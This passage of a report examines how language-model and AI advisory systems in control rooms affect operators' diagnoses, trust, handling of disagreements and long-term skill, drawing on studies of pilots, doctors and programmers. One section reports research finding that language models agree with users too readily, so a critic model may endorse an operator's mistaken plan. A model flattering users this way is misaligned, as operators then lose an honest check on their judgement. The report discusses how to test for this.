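| At least one of the two correct when working alone | 92.8% |

With the tool, the models were more accurate than they were alone, but less accurate than the tool by itself. In 295 cases the tool was right and the model alone had been wrong, and the model did not correct its answer in 140 of them. In 99 cases the model had been right and the tool was wrong, and the model switched to the wrong answer in only 15.

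The prompt described the tool's answer as something other than physical evidence, which may have encouraged the models to discount it. But telling them to weigh the two sources did not remove the shortfall. For now, it seems safer to let a tested tool make the diagnosis and have the language model explain it.

This loses some correct answers, because the model was sometimes right when the tool was wrong. A display could show both answers separately if the crew had a rule for settling disagreements.

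A language model that only explains still needs checking. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes VIPER, a tool for maintenance staff at nuclear plants that shades the model's text according to how well the source documents support it. The shading can expose an invented sentence but, like a citation, it cannot confirm that a sentence is true of the pump in question. VIPER also displays a confidence level for the diagnosis, so users have to distinguish confidence in the diagnosis from confidence in the text. In mid-2025 Yamani and colleagues were running experiments on whether such colour-coding affects people's behaviour, trust and eye movements, but had no results to report.

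### Chat or a permanent display

Cho and Lee's display keeps its main panels in fixed places, whereas many language-model products offer a chat window. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of interface in a study of 134 industrial managers. About half used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and the rest used a dashboard with charts and filters. Both groups had access to the same simulated factory data and did three tasks of increasing difficulty.

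| Task | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chat | Time with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s |
| Medium | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s |
| Hard | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s |

The chatbot clearly saved time over the dashboard on the easy task, but this advantage disappeared on the harder ones. Its small lead in accuracy also shrank as the tasks became harder. Chat users reported a lower workload on every task, though the difference was smaller on the hard one. They were no more willing than dashboard users to act on the information alone, but they were more willing to rely on it after checking it with another tool.

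The hard task always came last, so practice and fatigue may have affected the pattern. The participants were also managers looking at static data. In a control room the data change, which probably strengthens the case for a permanent display. A chat answer about the pressurizer level describes one moment and is out of date five minutes later. An operator weighing three possible causes also needs to compare several readings at once, which is hard when scrolling through a conversation.

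Chat would be more useful for a question such as when technicians last calibrated the level transmitter. The answer is a single fact that will not change during the upset, and the operator can confirm it in the record. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining conversation with a visual overview and evidence that users can verify. In a control room, the relevant live readings could open beside the chat answer.

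### Why operators may ignore the warnings

Operators could treat a diagnosis marked 60 percent as confirmed. Some of the Berlin students followed the aid even after opening readings that contradicted it, and a percentage is easier to overlook than a contradiction. A display also needs to show operators how to check the diagnosis. "Leak, 60 percent" gives them nothing to act on, so the display could add "compare the second level transmitter."

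Warnings also lose their value if there are too many. Suppose an aid gives 500 pieces of advice a year, ten of them wrong. If it marks 250 as doubtful, including nine of the wrong ones, only one warning in 28 concerns a real error, and operators will probably learn to skip the warnings, as they do with nuisance alarms. If it marks only 25, including six of the wrong ones, about one warning in four concerns a real error. But the other four errors have no warning, and operators who have come to depend on warnings may check unmarked advice less than they would if the aid never gave warnings.

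One way to reduce the number of warnings is to warn only when the most likely explanations call for different actions. If the software cannot determine which of two seals on a pump is leaking, and the crew would isolate the pump in either case, the display can show that uncertainty later. If the possible causes are a leak and a failed transmitter, which call for very different responses, the main screen should show the uncertainty even at 80 percent confidence.

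Some professionals object to judging an aid's reliability during an emergency. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, a preliminary study of pilots, tried two designs for an aid that helps choose where to divert a flight. One highlighted data the pilot should know about, and the other ranked the options. The pilots demanded an aid that was guaranteed to be trustworthy and refused to adjust their trust during an emergency. They seemed to prefer the design that highlighted data.

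Nobody can offer such a guarantee for a language model, and the study collected opinions without measuring whether the hints led to better decisions. But the pilots have a point about timing, because a crew with alarms sounding has little time to consider what 60, 30 and 10 percent imply. Crews could learn in training what the percentages imply. The display could then lead with the reading to check and keep the percentages beside it, so that a crew that ignored them would still look at the second transmitter.

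## How to handle disagreement between operator, model and procedure

An operator who checks the model's advice against a second transmitter may find that they disagree, and the written procedure may require something else. The crew then has to choose, often against a deadline. The choice is harder if the operator read the model's diagnosis before forming one, because the operator's opinion is then no longer independent of the model's. The main experiments on when to show advice tested pilots, blood-bank technologists and members of the public. None used a language model or control-room crews.

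### Four arrangements for one alarm

Suppose a vibration alarm sounds on a cooling-water pump. A plant could arrange the advice in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | First | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | The model blames a worn bearing and recommends switching pumps | The operator checks the advice | The operator accepts or rejects it |
| Operator decides first | The operator enters a diagnosis | The screen reveals the model's diagnosis | The operator keeps or changes the first answer |
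| Critic | The operator enters a plan | The model lists any problems with it | The operator revises the plan or goes ahead |
| Evidence only | The model lists possible causes, with readings for and against each | The operator looks for a reading that separates them | The operator chooses |

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives reasons to expect problems when people see an AI's analysis before doing their own. The paper presents a mathematical model of engineers looking for hazards in a new design, not an experiment, but much of it applies to diagnosis. People who start from an AI's list tend to think in its categories. They spend most of their time checking its items and doubt any idea of their own that is missing from it. Managers who see the AI finish in minutes may also allow less time for the work.

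Siddique multiplies these four effects. If each left an engineer with 80 percent of their ability to find what the AI missed (an invented figure), together they would leave 41 percent. When the engineer works before seeing the AI's answer, the first two effects disappear, but self-doubt can return once the answer appears. When the engineer and the AI work separately and someone merges the results, only the time pressure remains. The sizes of the effects are uncertain. For example, the claim that engineers spend 60 to 70 percent of their effort on checking is Siddique's estimate, not a measurement.

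### What pilots did with an early recommendation

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute flights around storms. Ten pilots had to sketch their own routes, and the computer worked out the fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools and saw a recommended route as soon as each case began.

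In the third of the four cases, the program, which had treated the weather forecast as certain, recommended a route between two large thunderstorms that might have merged. One of the ten pilots who could only sketch chose this route, as did three of those who could ask for a route and four of those who were shown it automatically. These numbers are too small to settle much, because even if the design made no difference, two groups of ten would differ by at least as much as one and four about 30 percent of the time.

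The first case is better evidence that recommendations influence people. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes took the computer's route, but only two of the ten sketchers chose it. Six sketchers kept further from the storm. To draw a route, sketchers had to zoom in and pick each leg, so they saw how close the shorter path came to the bad weather. Most of the pilots in the other groups looked at the national map and decided the route was fine. All these routes were reasonable, so the recommendation did no harm here.

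In the third case, nine of the ten pilots who were shown the poor route automatically also worked out a route on another side of the storms. Several of them noticed moderate turbulence on the western alternative, rejected it, and accepted the computer's route without examining it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred to go west. An operator could make the same mistake by ruling out a failed transmitter and then accepting the model's diagnosis of a leak without testing it.

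Working without recommendations also had drawbacks. In the second case, four sketchers chose a route that used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and three sketchers never looked at the winds. In the third, one sketcher flew around the whole storm and used 24 percent more fuel than a sensible route needed.

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer could offer the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. This resembles the evidence-only arrangement, since the pilot has to look at the weather to decide. They did not test this approach, and they warned that pilots might consider only the routes the computer offered. Operators should therefore be able to add their own entries to a plant's list of possible causes.

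### Deciding before seeing the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs meant to make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its answer and explanation at once. The three "forcing" designs required participants to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request the advice.

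| Result for picking the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing designs, people followed wrong advice a quarter less often, but they still did much worse on the meals where the advice was wrong than people with no AI did. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding before seeing the advice works better than a 30-second wait.

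Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that the forcing designs also made people reject some good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 67 percent with the forcing designs. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, and an aid is wrong only 2 percent of the time, the forcing designs would reduce harm overall only if following wrong advice were more than about 13 times as harmful as not following good advice. That would be true of many control-room decisions, but not routine ones.

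Operators who disagree with the model can also read another instrument, whereas these participants could only look at the same photograph again. Deciding first should be more useful when checking again provides new evidence.

### A model that only criticises

*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) defines a critiquing system as software that takes in a problem and the user's solution, then comments on the solution. Such a system can be useful even if it covers only part of the subject. For example, it can point out that a plan relies on a pump that is out for repair without being able to work out the right plan.

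Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, compared two versions of a rule-based aid that 32 certified technologists used to identify antibodies in patients' blood. One version completed parts of the analysis on request, and the other criticised the technologists' own analysis as they worked. Technologists made 29 percent more errors with the version that completed parts of the analysis. This was a pilot study, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller.

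*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports an earlier experiment in which technologists who used a critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than those who had no aid. These two studies are the best support for critics because the participants were professionals doing their own kind of work. However, unlike a blood sample, a plant changes while the person diagnosing it thinks.

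A critic may be swayed by the operator's plan, and this weakness matters more when the critic is a language model. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that language models tend to agree with users too readily, which reinforces what the users already believe. If an operator types "It's the transmitter, isn't it?", the model may find reasons to say yes. In the decide-first arrangement, software can prevent this by storing the model's diagnosis before showing it the operator's. Engineers cannot protect a critic in the same way, because it has to see the plan.

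Control-room teams can test whether the model agrees with whatever the operator proposes by giving it the same readings with the opposite plan. If it approves both, its approval is not evidence for either plan. They can also test whether it holds an objection when an operator pushes back. The model should withdraw the objection if the operator supplies a reading that resolves it, but not because the operator repeats the plan more firmly. The display could keep each objection open until someone enters such a reading, so that a change in the model's answer does not erase the original warning.

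When a critic finds nothing wrong, operators may take its silence as approval. It could list what it did and did not check, for example "pump availability and tank level checked, valve positions not checked".

Public criticism may also harm the operator's standing. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan courses with a simulated academic adviser. When the adviser made a mistake, people trusted the adviser less, even though the AI corrected every mistake before the final schedule. They did not trust the AI more for doing so. It made no significant difference whether the adviser had asked the AI to check or the AI had stepped in automatically.

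Those participants depended on the adviser and lacked the knowledge to check the advice, so colleagues in a control room may judge more fairly. Still, a plant could show routine criticism only to the operator who entered the plan and alert the supervisor if the operator goes ahead despite a serious objection.

### When a second model is a real second opinion

A company might use a second model to check the first. If each is wrong 2 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.04 percent of cases (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004).

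Now suppose that a tenth of each model's errors have a shared cause, such as a failed sensor that supplies both. These errors affect both models in 0.2 percent of cases. The remaining errors, 1.8 percent for each model, coincide by chance in another 0.03 percent. If *p* is the error rate and *β* the share of errors with a common cause, both models are wrong in

*β* × *p* + [(1 − *β*) × *p*]² = 0.002 + 0.000324 = 0.0023,

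or about 0.23 percent of cases.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Both models wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 0.04% |
| 10% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 1.01% |
| All | 2.00% |

A third model that read the same sensor would barely help, because the 0.2 percent would remain. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because two models using the same faulty sensor will probably give the same wrong answer. When two models fail for unrelated reasons, their wrong answers will often differ, which alerts the crew to a problem.

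If the two models shared a tenth of their errors, exactly one of them would be wrong in about 3.5 percent of cases. A crew that received 500 pieces of advice a year would see about 18 such disagreements. The first model would be right in half of them, so the crew would need to look for more evidence to decide which model to believe.

Engineers can measure how often two sources of advice are wrong together. In tests of seven language models and a statistical tool on the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the model and the tool were both wrong in 7.2 percent of cases, compared with the 5.9 percent expected if their errors were independent. Their errors were therefore close to independent, probably because the tool and the models work so differently. When exactly one of them was right, it was the tool about three times out of four, so a crew with no time to check would have done better to follow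 the tool.

A model that reviews its own proposals, as in the simulated acetone plant, is far from an independent check. Giving the reviewer a different name or role does not remove shared errors. The reviewer needs a different method or different data, and it should give its own answer before seeing the first one. If the main concern is a failed sensor, a second instrument is more useful than a second model.

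When an operator makes a diagnosis before seeing the model's, agreement between the two is useful evidence that the diagnosis is correct. Agreement is weaker evidence if the operator reads the model's diagnosis first, because the operator will then adopt some of the model's errors.

### A tower that may be filling

In this invented example, a crew is starting up a distillation tower. The level gauge at the bottom has read 62 percent for 20 minutes. During that time, meters have shown 100 tonnes an hour of liquid entering the tower and 70 leaving. Nothing is leaving from the top yet.

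Under the procedure, the crew should raise the heat if the level is between 50 and 70 percent. The model's output attributes the mismatch to the outlet meter and recommends reducing the feed by 10 percent while a technician checks the meter. The operator thinks the level gauge has stuck and the tower is filling, and wants to stop the feed.

The procedure and the model both depend on the same gauge, so when both treat the level as normal, that is only one piece of evidence against the operator's judgment. The screen should make it obvious that they share a gauge.

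| | Procedure | Model | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the plant | Level is in range | Outlet meter reads too low | Level gauge has stuck |
| Next action | Raise the heat | Cut the feed by 10% | Stop the feed |
| Depends on | Level gauge | Level gauge and inlet meter | Both flow meters |
| Expected pressure rise at the bottom | None | None | About 14 kPa |

The crew can use the last row to settle the disagreement. If the operator is right, liquid has built up at 30 tonnes an hour for 20 minutes, adding 10 tonnes. In a tower three metres across, that would raise the pressure at the bottom, relative to the top, by about 14 kilopascals (10,000 kg × 9.81 m/s² ÷ 7.07 m²). The screen should show the measured rise beside these predictions, along with the time left before the tower overflows. At that rate, a tower with room for another 15 tonnes will overflow in 30 minutes.

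A measured rise of 13 kilopascals would support the operator, who should then stop the feed. If the pressure has not changed, the model is probably right about the meter. A worker outside could confirm this by measuring how fast the product tank is filling.

The crew should not have to win the argument before acting. If *p* is the chance that the operator is right, *A* the harm from an overflow and *S* the cost of stopping the feed, stopping is better when

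*p* × *A* > *S*.

If an overflow would be 200 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the crew should stop the feed unless they are more than 99.5 percent sure that the operator is wrong. If 30 minutes are left and checking the pressure takes two, it still makes sense to check it first. The plant could set a limit of ten minutes, after which the operator stops the feed if nobody has found an independent reading.

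That calculation could justify stopping for almost any objection, but starting and stopping a plant has its own dangers. Whoever objects should therefore name a reading that does not fit, as the operator does here. With that condition, a plant could let any operator stop the feed without permission, but require the supervisor's agreement to continue while an objection is open. The model can raise an objection, but has no part in deciding whether to continue.

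The right default depends on what the disagreement is about. If the model's diagnosis matches the crew's and only its recommended action differs from the procedure, the crew should follow the procedure, because engineers reviewed it for that plant state. If the diagnoses differ, the procedure may not apply, so the crew should move the plant to a condition that is safe under every diagnosis they have not ruled out. In the tower, this means stopping the feed, and in a reactor, it usually means following the symptom-based emergency procedures.

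Shutting down is a poor default when it removes something the plant needs, such as cooling. Grid operators cannot simply switch off the grid, so they need a prepared fallback, such as reducing the flow on a line. If a procedure step would undo a safety function, as closing the feedwater valves would have done for Roth's crews, the supervisor should hold that step while the crew continues with the rest. If the plant reaches an automatic shutdown limit, nobody should block the shutdown because a model flags a sensor reading as wrong.

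Software should record the disagreement, since the crew will be busy. The log should include the operator's first diagnosis and the model's, with the times and the readings behind each. It should also show whose diagnosis changed, what new reading prompted the change, who made the decision, and what technicians later found. Without the first diagnoses, an operator who was talked out of a correct answer would look the same as one who had agreed all along. Managers should not use the log to punish wrong first answers, or operators will learn to enter vague ones.

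### Minutes, seconds and unwelcome steps

Entering a diagnosis before seeing advice may take an operator 30 seconds, or about four hours a year for 500 pieces of advice. That is little time overall, but much of it would fall during upsets, when the operator has least time to spare.

Operators may also dislike the extra step. In the meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that people rated the forcing designs as more complex than advice shown at once (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), although they were not significantly less willing to use them. People who trusted or liked their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a design by operator preference could therefore choose badly.

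The forcing designs may also help some people more than others. Among participants who enjoy hard thinking, the share who got both ingredients right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. But both groups got better at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient by a similar amount, so the difference may be limited to the harder part of the task.

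An operator who resents the step can defeat it by entering the same diagnosis every time just to see the advice. A short menu that includes "don't know yet" would make honest answers quicker. The plant could also require the step only before actions that are hard to reverse, which would keep it rare enough for operators to take seriously.

| Time before the crew must act | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
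| Seconds | Automatic protection or a practised response, with no model advice |
| One or two minutes | Recommendation first, with one independent reading to check |
| Several minutes to an hour | Operator decides first, and a critic checks actions that are hard to reverse |
| Hours | Evidence for and against each cause, then a second opinion from different data |

These boundaries are a judgement, and each plant would need to time its crews to set its own. A recommendation comes first in the second row only because there is no time for anything better, so it should come from a tool that engineers have tested on that type of fault. A critic could still interrupt in that row if the problem fits in a few words, such as "standby pump has no power".

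The plant should set the arrangement for each type of event in advance and train crews on it, so that they don't first learn during an upset that the screen works differently. The time limits should also allow for error in estimating how long the crew has. The operator at the tower had 30 minutes, which was enough to compare diagnoses and read the pressure. An operator with only three minutes should stop the feed and discuss the level gauge afterwards.

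## What long use of advice does to operators' skill

The operator at the tower could challenge the model because they knew that the flows did not fit a steady level. Operators who rely on a model for that reasoning for years may lose the ability, and those who start their careers with one may never gain it. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, treat these as separate problems. They warn that people may notice neither problem, because results stay good while the aid is working.

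No study appears to have followed control-room operators through years of using advice. The best evidence comes from studies of airline pilots, doctors and programmers, and only the programmers used a language model.

### Pilots who noticed the fault but did not always find it

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, most of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it.

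The pilots' hand-flying held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off, but when the group flew that way, they strayed from an assigned course only once in 48 assignments during the arrival. Errors in speed and altitude were more common, though not significantly more so than with the autopilot on.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. Fifteen tuned the radio beacon correctly, so they still knew how to use the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one finished without an error. Casner told Inside Science that keeping a picture of the flight in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

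The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the warnings that normally announce them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Left the assigned path or neared a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagging altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Wrong heading | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| False airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The pilots nearly always noticed something was odd, but many did not look for a second reading. All five who failed to cross-check the altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off at least four stall warnings before they resolved the problem.

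This task is the closest in these studies to diagnosing a plant upset. A pilot with a lagging altimeter and an operator with a stuck level gauge both have to work out which instrument to trust. The automation is less similar, since the flight computer navigates by itself and an advisory system only makes suggestions.

However, Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no comparison group, so they could not measure a loss. Some pilots may never have been good at these tasks, and the copilot had instructions not to help. They describe a 1971 experiment that tested pilots once they had trained to proficiency and again after four months without flying. The pilots kept their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations declined significantly. The experiment shows which skills fade without practice, but it did not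 measure how much automation reduces practice.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills by paying attention to what the automation does. That would be encouraging for control rooms, but less attentive pilots may simply perform worse.

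### A detection aid in Poland and Norway

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared the same doctors before and after four Polish clinics introduced AI software. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The software marks possible growths on the screen, and the clinics switched it on for some days and off for others.

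The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with the software. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, which would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

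Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, fewer than they had found unaided before they started using it, although the difference was not significant. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the software's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at finding adenomas. But a change in patients or workload could have lowered the detection rates both with and without the software, and seems at least as likely an explanation.

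A trial in Norway found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before and 27.2 percent after, though the margin of error includes a fall to about 23 percent. The software also had not improved these doctors' detection while it was on, so they may never have relied on it.

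Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish effect, if real, may be temporary. They tested doctors who had permanently lost the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A control room would be more like the Polish clinics, since an operator might lose the aid for one shift and have it back the next.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in the Polish colonoscopy study, and lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation for that study's result. Spotting a growth on a screen is like noticing a slow change on a trend graph, and involves little of the reasoning about causes that follows. The colonoscopy evidence is therefore more relevant to omission errors than to diagnosis.

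### Programmers who learned with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment on the other kind of loss. In it, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

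The group with the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

The gap was widest on debugging, which means finding out why code fails. Programmers without the assistant ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, while those with it ran into one. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by running into errors and fixing them.

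Some people with the assistant still learned a lot.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
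| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% |

People who had the assistant do their debugging scored lowest, and that use is the most like asking a model what is wrong with a pump. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so copying a model's diagnosis into the shift log would probably teach an operator very little.

These groups are very small, and people chose how to work, so the more able or curious may have asked better questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse at the end, but they may have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest.

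Debugging resembles plant diagnosis because both work back from a symptom to a hidden cause. But a programmer can rerun code as often as they like, while an operator sees few real upsets and cannot repeat them. The operator therefore loses more practice each time a model diagnoses an upset first. Shen and Tamkin's experiment lasted about an hour, so it does not show whether the gap would persist over months of work.

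### New operators and ready-made guidance

At the Port Arthur refinery, the alarm guidance seemed most valuable for new operators, who also have the least skill to check it. Similarly, in the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors raised their detection rate from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software, while the experienced doctors did not improve.

After the software was removed, the less experienced doctors were at 36.3 percent, not significantly different from where they started. By then they had about 17 more months of experience, which might be expected to improve their results. So the software could have slowed their learning without causing a visible fall.

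A refinery could also use its guidance for teaching. When an alarm leaves enough time, a new operator could name the likely cause and the response before opening the guidance page. Trainers could also turn old alarms into practice cases, with the recorded outcome as the answer.

The system's usage data are unlikely to reveal a problem with operators' skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such data mostly show how people use skills they already have, not whether newcomers are gaining them. The paper also says that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

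### Practice without the aid

The simplest remedy, scheduling some work without the aid, may not be enough. The Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without the software after it arrived, so if the software did cause the decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

The kind of practice matters too. Eleven of Casner's 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot but left on the flight director, a display that tells the pilot how to steer. Casner and colleagues doubt that flying this way keeps instrument-reading skills sharp. An operator who moves valves by hand on a model's recommendation gets much the same kind of practice.

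Having operators work unaided during real upsets would also lead to more wrong actions. In the earlier invented example, 10 percent of cases ended in a wrong action without the aid, compared with 1.1 percent with it when operators checked half the advice. If operators handled every tenth case alone, the overall rate would rise to about 2.0 percent.

Suppose this practice kept the operators' own error rate from doubling to 20 percent, and also kept the share of the aid's errors that they miss when checking from doubling. If the aid were down 2 percent of the time, the benefit would be about 0.3 percentage points, only a third of the harm. On these figures, operators should practise on quiet shifts and in simulators instead. On a quiet shift they can practise predicting what a trend will do next, but difficult faults will rarely occur.

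Some direct evidence supports refresher sessions. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) describes research on skill decay in which even minor refreshers had an effect. In *What should I do now?*, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. Neither source covers whether refreshers work for people who return to an AI aid the next day.

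Operators can also practise explaining a diagnosis. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose that trainee surgeons make their own assessment, then see the AI's, and then say what it added and where it might be wrong. The proposal comes from an editorial rather than an experiment, and the closest evidence for it is the pattern Shen and Tamkin found among programmers. In a control-room simulator, a trainer could ask which reading would prove the diagnosis wrong, since that is harder to answer with a fluent but empty explanation.

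### Requalifying operators

US rules require licensed nuclear operators to complete a requalification programme at least every two years, with an operating test each year. Federal process-safety rules require refresher training for refinery and chemical plant operators at least every three years, but they don't require an operator's licence or a simulator test.

If the advisory system is always on during a simulator test, examiners learn only how well the operator and the model do together. Examiners should run part of the test with the system off and another part with it giving wrong advice. They should also test before refresher training, because a test taken afterwards doesn't show how well operators could have handled an upset the month before.

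The right interval between skill tests is uncertain. The pilots in the 1971 experiment lost cognitive skill within four months, so a yearly test could come too late. But those pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas operators with an aid still watch the plant every day.

In Casner's experiment, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the three faults no better than pilots who had not. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. Examiners could avoid this by changing the faults each time and not announcing them in advance.

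A test also shows who has a skill but does not teach it to those who lack it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice records suggested reliance on AI tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to elite contests. The paper attributes this exception to selection, because qualifying for contests that prohibit AI favours people who use it to supplement their practice and excludes those who use it as a substitute. A plant cannot exclude a large share of its crew, so it needs time and money to retrain operators who fail.

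### Planting bad advice on a live plant

Bye worries about a new generation of operators who have only ever monitored and reviewed. He speculates that mixing bad advice with good could keep them making judgements, and wonders whether a language model's tendency to invent things could become a strength.

Giving operators deliberately bad advice on a live plant would add errors faster than it might remove them. Suppose managers inserted enough bad advice to double the aid's error rate from 2 to 4 percent. Operators who had been checking half the advice would have to check about 80 percent of it just to keep wrong actions at 1.1 percent.

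Software could make this safer by blocking the action before any valve moves when an operator accepts planted advice. But operators would then learn that the system catches their mistakes, and might take the absence of a correction as confirmation. The software would not stop them when the model made an error of its own.

Planting false advice to test operators could also make them trust the system too little. An operator might reject good advice during an upset because it looked like a test. Crews who know that their employer puts false statements on one screen may begin to doubt the others, including the alarms. The practice is much better suited to simulator training, as in the Berlin experiments.

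### Skills that a plant could give up

Some lost skills may not matter. Macnamara and colleagues accept that people may no longer need a skill if AI becomes nearly perfect at the task in nearly all circumstances. Keeping up a skill takes training time, which a plant might better use for something else. Nuclear operators can read from a meter how far the water is below boiling, so they do not need to work it out from tables. But when two meters show different values, operators still have to decide which one to trust.

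Whether operators can safely lose a skill should depend on whether the plant stays safe without it when the aid is wrong or missing. High average accuracy is not enough, because the skill matters most in those rare cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's new rule for advanced reactors, Part 53, makes a similar distinction. *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (Morrow and Hughes Green, 2026) explains that the rule separates plants that can handle an accident entirely on their own from those that need an operator to act.

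The plant also has to withstand an operator who does the wrong thing, as the crew at Three Mile Island did when they cut back the emergency injection. A company that wants to stop training a diagnostic skill should therefore show that an operator who follows bad advice cannot defeat the automatic protection.

Most existing plants could not show this for every upset, but they could consider it one skill at a time and should be slower to give up skills that are hard to rebuild. The people who can diagnose a fault unaided also train newcomers, review procedures and judge whether the model is right. If they all retire, the plant may have nobody who can recognize that it still needs their skills.

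## How to test an advisory system with operators, and what regulators require

A company that wants to know whether its operators could overrule the advice or manage without it has to test them. US regulators already expect crew tests for many nuclear control-room changes, but they designed those tests around displays and controls, not advice that may be wrong.

### How the NRC reviews a control-room change

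NRC staff use a guide, NUREG-0711 (2012), to judge how well a design suits the people who will operate it. Three of its 12 parts matter most for an advisory system. First, the company analyses the operators' tasks to find out what information and controls they need. Then it tries out designs while it can still change them. Finally, in *integrated system validation*, crews run the whole system in a simulator, and the company compares their performance with criteria it set beforehand.

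Much of the guidance on crew tests would also apply to an advisory system. The participants should be licensed operators who had no part in the design or in earlier trials, and the designers should not run the test. The scenarios should include failed instruments, lost displays and events that the procedures do not fully cover. One example is a ruptured steam generator tube when the radiation monitors have also failed. Without the monitors that helped the Indian Point crew, operators would see only small changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes.

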